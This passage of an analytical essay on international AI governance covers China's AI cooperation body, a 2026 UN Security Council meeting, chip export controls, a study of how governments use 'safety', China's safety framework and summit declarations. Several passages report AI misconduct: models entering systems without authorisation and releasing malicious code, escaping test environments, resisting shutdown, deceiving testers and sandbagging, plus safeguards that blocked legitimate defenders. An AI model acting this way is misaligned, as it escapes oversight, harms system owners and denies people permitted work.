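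China has offered these countries their own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China launched it a year later with 29 countries. Roytburg reports that no major Western democracy joined. China presents it to the developing world as a way to share AI and prevent a few American companies from dominating. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN that the organisation was a concrete step towards developing AI "for good, and for all", as quoted in Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

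Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which members could use. Members could also gain from training or computing power if the organisation provides them. But the organisation can't set rules for most of the strongest models, because they come from American companies and the United States isn't a member. Members that rely on Chinese technology could also replace one dependence with another. Published weights give them partial protection, because they keep their copy of a model even if relations with China deteriorate, but they would still need chips to run it and a newer model to replace it.

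### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, on 23 September 2026. France called the meeting during its Council presidency. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the summer's accidents had prompted it. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he cited versions of Anthropic's Claude that had entered a company's systems without authorisation and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

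The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach, an example of the harm an AI developer can cause in a country that doesn't regulate it.

Four people from outside government spoke. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals:

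- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do.
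- Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would then need ways to verify each other's commitments and to warn one another of serious incidents.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. He thought the greatest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

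Altman added that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Governments disagreed about who should make them. Barrot wanted states to write rules together through the UN, so that AI would not develop faster than people could assess and control it. Britain's foreign secretary said the world would get AI's great benefits only with regulation in place. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned against any "drift toward global governance".

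China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security). Russia's delegate agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide how, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules while their positions differ so much.

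Pakistan raised both safety and access to AI, concerns that other speakers tended to separate. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave first priority to human control over AI and took calls to slow frontier development seriously. But he warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". He said existing divides would widen if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back. Because "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all", he argued, decisions about them could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals".

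Safety rules can have this effect even when nobody intends it. OpenAI can afford a licence that requires months of expensive testing, but a university in Lahore perhaps could not. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily comply with the system Altman and Amodei proposed. A threshold like California's would exempt small developers, but not a newcomer that caught up with the leading companies.

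Delangue gave a more immediate example from the July attack. When his engineers tried to use closed American models to respond to it, the models' safeguards blocked them, presumably because defending a network involves the same subjects as breaking into one. They used an open model from China instead. Safeguards therefore restricted the company under attack while OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards.

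This is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders. It is weaker evidence for open models in general, because an attacker can download the same model, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the developer has discovered a danger. Hugging Face also hosts open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in them. A supplier of closed models could give verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, which would have met Hugging Face's need. But the supplier would then decide who counts as a defender, and a hospital in a country under American sanctions might not qualify.

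### Are chip controls a safety measure?

American controls on exports of AI chips raise both concerns. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced chips and much of the equipment for making them. Chips are practical to control because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and very few factories can make them. A finished model is harder to control because anyone who has the file can copy it.

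The US government justified the controls by saying that China would use advanced computing to develop weapons, improve military decisions and abuse human rights. A catastrophic-risk researcher could add that with fewer chips, fewer developers could train dangerous models, and there would be more time to make those models safe. But Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in September 2022 that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. That is a reason to restrict a rival even if it uses its chips responsibly.

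The controls fit Sullivan's reason better because they depend on the buyer's country or ownership and on the intended use, not on whether the buyer tests its models or can contain its agents. The July attack did not make it harder for OpenAI to buy chips, and excellent safeguards would not exempt a Chinese laboratory.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD also agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain less powerful chips sold to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for 25%. A payment doesn't make a chip any safer, and these deals suggest that the government was willing to trade some of the protection provided by export controls for revenue. Defenders can answer that America still withheld its best chips, and that selling older ones keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Loosening the controls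 was also among Xi Jinping's main requests when he met Trump in September 2026, which made the controls part of a wider bargain.

Other countries have reason to worry that security restrictions will limit them too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close allies buy chips freely and limited sales to most of the world, including India. The rule was partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, which was a real problem, but it would also have let Washington decide how fast India could build data centres. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. Governments can also use security as a reason to block imports. ORF Middle East warns that security could become a non-tariff trade barrier, citing Western calls to ban DeepSeek's R1 even though users can run it on their own computers without sending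 data to China.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists supply cut-offs, which Washington calls a protection, among the risks of AI. This is partly a complaint about American policy expressed as a safety concern, but it also describes a real vulnerability, since a hospital or power company that relies on AI needs chips and software updates. In 2025 China itself restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets, citing national security.

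The chip controls are therefore best understood as a national-security measure that may also reduce catastrophic risk, and both governments have bargained over them. A control designed mainly for safety would apply to dangerous developers in any country, including the United States, and would let buyers regain access by meeting published standards. Pakistan's objection would have less force against such a rule, though it would still matter who wrote the standards and who could afford to meet them.

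## Whether governments that say "safety" mean the same thing

The United States and China could disagree over chips and access to AI even if they understood each other perfectly. A more pessimistic explanation is that they and the European Union use the same words to mean different things. If so, all three could sign a declaration on "AI safety" without committing to anything in common.

### The argument that they govern different things

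Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue for the pessimistic explanation in five steps:

1. The EU, the United States and China use the same words about AI, such as "safety", "risk" and "accountability".
2. In each one's official documents, those words appear alongside different terms.
3. The pattern of terms reflects the institutions that carry out policy, so it shows what they actually govern. In the EU this is a product that someone must certify before sale. In the United States it is a system whose makers should improve its reliability. In China it is a service that must not disturb public order.
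4. Governments can coordinate only if they govern the same thing or have a rule for converting one government's results into another's. For AI they have neither.
5. Technical adjustments therefore can't bring the three systems into line.

Guo and Zhang call this condition "structural incommensurability". In their view, officials can understand each other's documents and agree on principles, but problems arise when each administration acts on those principles.

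Suppose a company has certified a credit-scoring model under the EU's rules and wants to offer a chatbot built on it to the Chinese public. Its EU documents show how it designed and tested the scoring model. China's internet regulator, the CAC, wants to know how the chatbot answers questions on 31 listed risks, some of them political. The documents for one regulator can't replace those for the other, even if the two regulators are on good terms.

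Guo and Zhang conclude that governments need ways to translate between their systems more than they need universal standards. They also reject rivalry as an explanation, reasoning that governments can't compete over a single asset if they are not governing the same thing. This argument goes too far, because the United States and China both want the most advanced chips, whatever each means by safety.

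### How the study measures meaning

Guo and Zhang collected policy documents from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their software joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, then recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 terms.

Two common words will often share a window by chance. The study corrects for this with a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

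score = log₂ [*P*(*x*,*y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))] / −log₂ *P*(*x*,*y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain one term, *P*(*y*) the share that contain the other, and *P*(*x*,*y*) the share that contain both. The score is 1 if the terms always appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and negative if they appear together less often than that. If "safety" and "health" each appear in 100 of 1,000 windows, we would expect them to share ten windows by chance. If they share 50, the score is about 0.54.

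| | Closest term to "safety" | Score | Windows with that term | Windows shared with "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | Stability (*wending*) | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

The study also ranks terms by their connections to other well-connected terms, and treats the highest-ranking ones as the points where governments exercise power. In the EU, these include conformity assessment; in the United States, education, employment and finance; and in China, generated content and labelling.

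### What the figures can support

The American result is too weak to show what the country governs. The window moves along a text one term at a time, so a single mention of a word falls inside exactly 15 windows, which is the total for "robustness". The next closest term, "reliability", also appears in 15 windows and shares 12 of them with "safety". One sentence that listed safety, robustness and reliability together could have produced both results. The column headings in the American table seem to be out of order, but only the reading used here reproduces the published scores.

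The EU result is based on much more data, but it still doesn't show that safety means health, because the AI Act repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights as separate things to protect. Product law usually mentions health and safety together, though, so the result supports the claim that the Act treats AI largely as a product.

For China, the meaning of "stability" is ambiguous. Guo and Zhang take it to mean social order, but it can also mean that a service doesn't break down. Article 13 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI uses it in that second sense when it requires providers to keep their services safe, stable and continuous. A count of neighbouring words can't separate the two senses. The Chinese score is also hard to compare with the others because the word *anquan* (safety or security) appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows. By the study's formula, a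 term as frequent as "stability" could therefore score no more than about 0.26, even if it always appeared with *anquan*.

The choice of documents affects the results too. Labelling ranks high for China at least partly because China issued detailed rules on labelling AI content in 2025. A European sample built around the Digital Services Act would make the EU look much more like a content regulator.

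American policy has also changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the only American text that the study names. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the new approach as promoting innovation and keeping regulation from slowing the industry. According to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, an executive order and a memorandum from June 2026 treat AI safety as a matter of national security.

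Even the revoked order fits the study's description badly. The order singled out a class of powerful models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable major cyberattacks or evade human control. California's catastrophe law later used much the same list. These dangers have little to do with optimising a product, and a search for words near "safety" could miss them because a text can define them without using that word.

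Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may not match enforcement. California and New York define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way but set very different deadlines for reporting an incident. Governments that use different words can also do similar things. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), points out that China's framework has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 computing operations. California's threshold is also 10^26.

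Governments can cooperate without governing the same thing. Under a 1998 agreement, approved American and European laboratories can test telecoms equipment against each other's rules. Neither side had to adopt the other's idea of a safe product. The same approach could work for AI when the behaviour is easy to observe. In August 2026, for instance, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the controls of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials in London and Beijing can agree that this happened, though they may disagree about what to do.

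### Three versions of China's framework

China is the hardest case for the view that governments mean the same thing by "safety", because its binding AI rules focus so heavily on political content. But its AI Safety Governance Framework covers much more. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest version, lists research institutes and companies among the drafters.

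| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility: AI gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence; prevention becomes a governing principle | Describes cases in which models resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broke out of tests |
| Weapons | AI could make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier for non-experts to obtain | Proposes keeping sensitive knowledge out of training data | Opening principles call for research on agreed rules for catastrophic risks |
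| Bias | A flaw in algorithms and a cause of wider social discrimination | Remains among the risks | Traced to design choices, training data and labelling; synthetic data may amplify it |
| Content | Illegal and harmful output | Remains a central concern | Illegal output caused by attacks or unsuitable training data |
| Supply chains | Foreign restrictions could cut off chips, software and tools | Repeats the concern | Adds services to the list |

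The treatment of loss of control has changed most. Version 1.0, available in English as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), classed it as a future ethical risk. Version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some models have already rewritten or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, that others have recognised a test and hidden what they could do, and that models have escaped isolation and broken into real systems to improve their test scores. The last of these matches the attack on Hugging Face, although the framework names no company. Its preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

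The framework's main advance on weapons came in version 2.0. According to China Daily, a state newspaper, this version explained that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear and other weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement of the problem. Version 2.0 also warned that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through AI systems that search outside documents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the framework recognises both main routes to an AI catastrophe, weapons and loss of control.

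An American safety researcher would recognise most of this but find some parts strange. Version 3.0 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. It also treats illegal output as a safety failure, and in China illegal output includes political speech. The framework is therefore good evidence for Guo and Zhang's view that *anquan* covers an unusually wide range of things, but poor evidence for their view that governments have no common object, because a broad definition of safety can include the same danger as a narrow one.

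National interest may also affect which dangers the framework emphasises. TC260 faults closed models because outsiders can't easily audit safeguards that one company designed alone. The criticism is fair, and it also suits a country whose leading companies publish their models' weights. But in version 3.0, TC260 also acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't update every copy. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprint of a state television interview, the framework prohibits certain conduct by people who download and use open models.

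### Guidance and binding rules

None of this has the force of the rules on content. The filing test for chatbots covers subversion but not biological weapons or loss of control. The framework covers both of those dangers, but it is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising companies.

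China's framework may not stay voluntary for long. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. China finished its standards on labelling AI content within a year of version 1.0. Version 2.0 grades a system by its level of intelligence, how people use it and how widely. Ten days after that version appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

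*China's new AI rules*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), finds that earlier regulations dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, and that the 2026 rules on agents and AI companions raise problems well beyond these. Guidelines on agents from May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say users should keep the final decision.

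Testing is less advanced. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Version 3.0 combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, an official from one of the CAC's technical centres says China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

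The distinction between guidance and law matters, but critics should apply it to the United States as well as China. The American federal government also relies on voluntary tests for dangerous capabilities, and the binding American rules come from a few states. Anyone who takes voluntary guidance as proof that Beijing doesn't care about catastrophic risk would have to conclude the same about Washington.

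### Whether China's concern is serious

Sheehan and Singer see serious and growing concern in Beijing about large-scale risks, while Alex Colville of China Media Project reads political control as the main purpose of "safety" in Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding rules, and they expect it to remain the priority. They also point out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control. A government that wants political control therefore has a selfish reason to take that risk seriously.

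Chinese leaders' public statements on AI safety have become stronger. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. It collected such statements to show that China might cooperate, so its selection leaves out contrary evidence.

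In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* explains the party's thinking to its own officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreigners would be, though it creates no duty for any developer.

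Companies and researchers have also made commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier risks. The pledge resembles the promises of Western companies, but it sets no threshold at which a company must hold back a model.

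In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence "a pivotal moment" but says that it faces substantial challenges at home. The association is a network of existing bodies whose main job has been to represent Chinese experts abroad. It gives foreign researchers someone to talk to but has no power to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

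Evidence about actual priorities is less encouraging than the speeches. AI Safety in China reports that in late 2025 a major state-linked think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on technology, describes a government research institute's safety benchmark whose topics included "Appeal for power", but the benchmark's early 2025 update reported results only for hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

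Those examples predate the incidents of 2026, and priorities may have changed since. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI, and that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had a staged release. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged in May that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that the government had not made up its mind about it.

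Sceptics also doubt that Beijing would keep an international promise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), the China specialist Melanie Hart says that Beijing used earlier talks mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports a suspicion that China would use safety talks as a cover for complaining about export controls.

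These objections concern China's reliability as a partner rather than what it fears. A government can sincerely fear a danger and still break an agreement about it, or use the talks to ask for chips. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". This suggests that Beijing's concern doesn't extend to slowing its own companies, at least on terms that an American company proposes, though Trump rejected a slowdown too.

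The evidence suggests that Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously in their planning, but that political content is still the clearest reason a chatbot is kept off the market. A rule that blocked a Chinese model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of its political content, would be much stronger evidence of concern than more official speeches.

### One model, three behaviours

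In a hypothetical case, a company offers a general-purpose model to the public worldwide. The model gives a user expert help in making a pathogen more dangerous. A bank uses it to score loan applicants, and its scores lead the bank to reject reliable borrowers from one ethnic group much more often than those from other groups. When a user asks about Tiananmen in 1989, the model answers accurately that soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders in Beijing, killing hundreds and perhaps thousands.

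| Authority | Help with a pathogen | Unfair credit scores | Accurate answer about 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Unsafe: a systemic risk that the developer must assess and reduce | Unlawful now if unjustified; specific duties to check for bias from December 2027 | No objection |
| California | Unsafe if it creates a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Outside the catastrophe law; civil rights law may apply | No objection |
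| US federal government | A danger that it tests for if the company agrees | Illegal if intentional; the credit regulator no longer counts unequal effects | No objection; a refusal could count against a federal supplier |
| UK AI Security Institute | A danger that it tests for | Outside its work | Outside its work |
| China | A danger in the framework, but not a listed item in the filing test | Data protection law requires fair automated decisions | Unsafe: forbidden content |

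All five authorities regard a model's help with a pathogen as dangerous, and one good safeguard could satisfy them all, but their powers differ. California's law makes the developer publish and follow a safety plan but doesn't ban the model. New York and Illinois have passed laws that also require disclosure about tests for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). China's regulator could probably object on the broad ground of harm to national security.

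Most of these governments prohibit some unfair lending, but few of their officials would call unfair credit scores an "AI safety" problem, and the governments disagree about what proves that lending is unfair. A European court might ask the bank to justify the unequal results, while the American credit regulator would look for unequal treatment. The bank would have to choose a measure of fairness, and could choose one strict enough for the most demanding regulator.

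No such choice exists for the answer about 1989. The CAC would treat that answer as a reason to keep the model from the public in mainland China, while an American agency that had bought the model to answer factual questions could complain if the model refused to give it. Both governments are judging the same answer and know what it means, but they disagree about whether people should be allowed to read it. This obstacle is different from the one Guo and Zhang describe, which is the absence of a common object. The company can comply with both governments only by giving different answers in different places.

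## What joint declarations on AI safety agreed and left out

Governments agreed on joint declarations at AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (2023), in Seoul (2024), in Paris (2025) and in New Delhi (2026). Over that period, the number of countries endorsing the declaration more than tripled, but by 2026 it no longer covered catastrophic risk, discrimination or accountability. None of the declarations is legally binding.

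### Four summits

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the first list | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for farming |
| Refusals and absences | No public refusal | China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign | The US and the UK refused | The US, the UK, China and Russia all signed |
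| Catastrophic risk | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes, as "severe risks" | No | No |
| Discrimination | Yes, as fairness and bias | No, only diversity | No, only equality in general | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information integrity | Yes, as disinformation and deceptive content | No | Yes | No |
| Access to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, a priority | Yes, the main subject |

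Access to AI is the only one of these subjects in all four declarations.

The United States and China both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories were most concerned about the risks that the most capable models pose in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about harm from both deliberate misuse and accidents. They also listed fairness, accountability, privacy and other concerns, and called all of them "critically important". The declaration lets each government classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which probably made it easier for such different governments to sign. China can count subversion as a risk, for example, even if the United States does not.

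In Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate texts. The leaders' *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) promised to protect "democratic values", and only ten countries and the EU signed it. The ministers' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the most precise of the summit documents. It describes two kinds of severe risk, that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

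The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government presented this plan as a central result of the meeting. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised in Seoul to publish their own thresholds by the Paris summit.

The Paris statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains no thresholds. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. It also declares that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", a capitalized term that social media companies use as a department name. It then promises more work on transparency and on the risks of AI to "information integrity", the only risk it explicitly names. The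 Wire, an Indian news site, counted 61 countries behind the statement, slightly more than the first official list.

### The refusals in Paris and the signatures in New Delhi

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration "apparently for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question in the House of Lords, wrote that the British government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and thought the text avoided the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

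The American government gave no official reasons for not signing. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* cites reports that the government objected to references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, according to a transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Deseret News (2025) reported that he also described content moderation as "authoritarian censorship". A declaration with more about security might have satisfied Britain, but Vance would probably still have objected to one with "inclusive" in its title.

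A year later both governments signed a much less demanding declaration in New Delhi. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to building trust, but the measures it recognises for achieving this are mostly technical or voluntary. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

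The United States signed the declaration without softening its policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI" and called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The words "climate" and "equity" do not appear in the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the signature may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Washington opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

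A revised draft sent to EU governments on 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration, already had almost the same wording as the final text and did not mention safety or risk (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Safety was therefore not removed at the last minute, though earlier drafts may have contained more, and India may have left the subject out because it expected American objections.

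Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain, because its reasons for refusing in Paris applied even more strongly there. The New Delhi declaration was vaguer about governance and barely addressed national security. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which suggests that it did not want to differ from its ally. It may also have decided that a declaration with so few demands was not worth refusing.

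Supporters of the New Delhi summit defend its shift in focus from safety to spreading AI's benefits. Singh (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that spreading these benefits is a legitimate organising principle for cooperation, and that countries need not deal with safety first. A government whose hospitals have no radiologists can reasonably set its priorities this way. But the declaration commits no one to pay for computing power or to supply a model. Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan, which all argued for access at the UN later that year, are not on the ministry's list of signatories.

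Critics thought the text was weak because it had to suit everyone. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told AFP that Washington's endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that human-rights advocates complained about the lack of binding safeguards.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

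The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States and China each led one and co-sponsored the other. The US-led resolution, adopted in March, is on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It covers discrimination, human rights, information integrity and access, but not the kind of catastrophic harm described in the Bletchley Declaration. The China-led resolution, adopted in July, concentrates on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

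The resolutions set different priorities for the same technology, and a government could support both without changing its policy. The leaders in Seoul wrote that the American-led resolution had "solidified the global understanding" of the need for safeguards. That was optimistic, because the resolution left each country to decide what the safeguards should prevent.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Paris summit that the world must not divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and offered the United Nations as a platform to prevent it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent forums. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets every member state discuss AI, including those not invited to Bletchley Park. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue for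 Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments don't have to negotiate a declaration.

These limits did not persuade the United States. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A week later in New Delhi, Kratsios cited the Dialogue, months before its meeting in Geneva, as an example of a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". The United States was therefore objecting to a UN role in AI, whatever the panel might conclude.

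The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, went further and wrote a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day. China and Russia have not signed. Governments that ratify the treaty must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for accountability, respect equality and give people a remedy when AI violates their rights. The treaty has no specific rules on catastrophic risk or on access to AI for poorer countries.

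The treaty shows that governments can agree on binding language if they start from a similar idea of what AI threatens, though they still disagreed about who should have to comply. It covers government bodies and companies acting for them, but each country chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to other private companies or to deal with those companies by other means. The treaty excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to work that protects national security. A country that uses all of these options could ratify the treaty and change little about how its AI companies behave.

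### The network of safety institutes

The leaders in Seoul also agreed to link their government testing bodies. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) called for cooperation "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

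Members run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. In one exercise, led by Singapore, they tried harmful requests in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English. The members also found they could not rely on an AI model alone to grade the answers, because its grades sometimes differed from those of human reviewers. Another exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cybersecurity risks.

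Joint testing is more useful than most of the declarations because testers in Nairobi and London can find out whether they would score the same model answer the same way, even if they disagree about what governments should do with a model that fails.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a method and leaves out the purpose, which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. Brookings found in March 2026 that the American institute was still active in the network. A government can measure almost anything, including whether a model praises its leaders, so the new name is even less specific than the old one about which harms the members want to prevent.

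China and Russia are outside the network. Its founders included only one African country and none from Latin America, and India was not a founder. Members can test a Chinese model once its developer publishes the weights, as Britain did with Kimi K3. But they can't use the network to question the developer or test an unreleased version, and Chinese testers can't use it to compare methods with foreign testers.

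### How different meanings get in the way

Vague words help governments agree on a text but leave them with the same dispute when they try to apply it. In the Seoul ministers' statement, for example, twenty-seven governments agreed that some risks were "severe" and planned to define where severity began. The Paris statement did not address the question, and lawmakers then answered it separately. California set figures for casualties and damage, while the EU set none. Companies still have no common standard for when a model is too dangerous.

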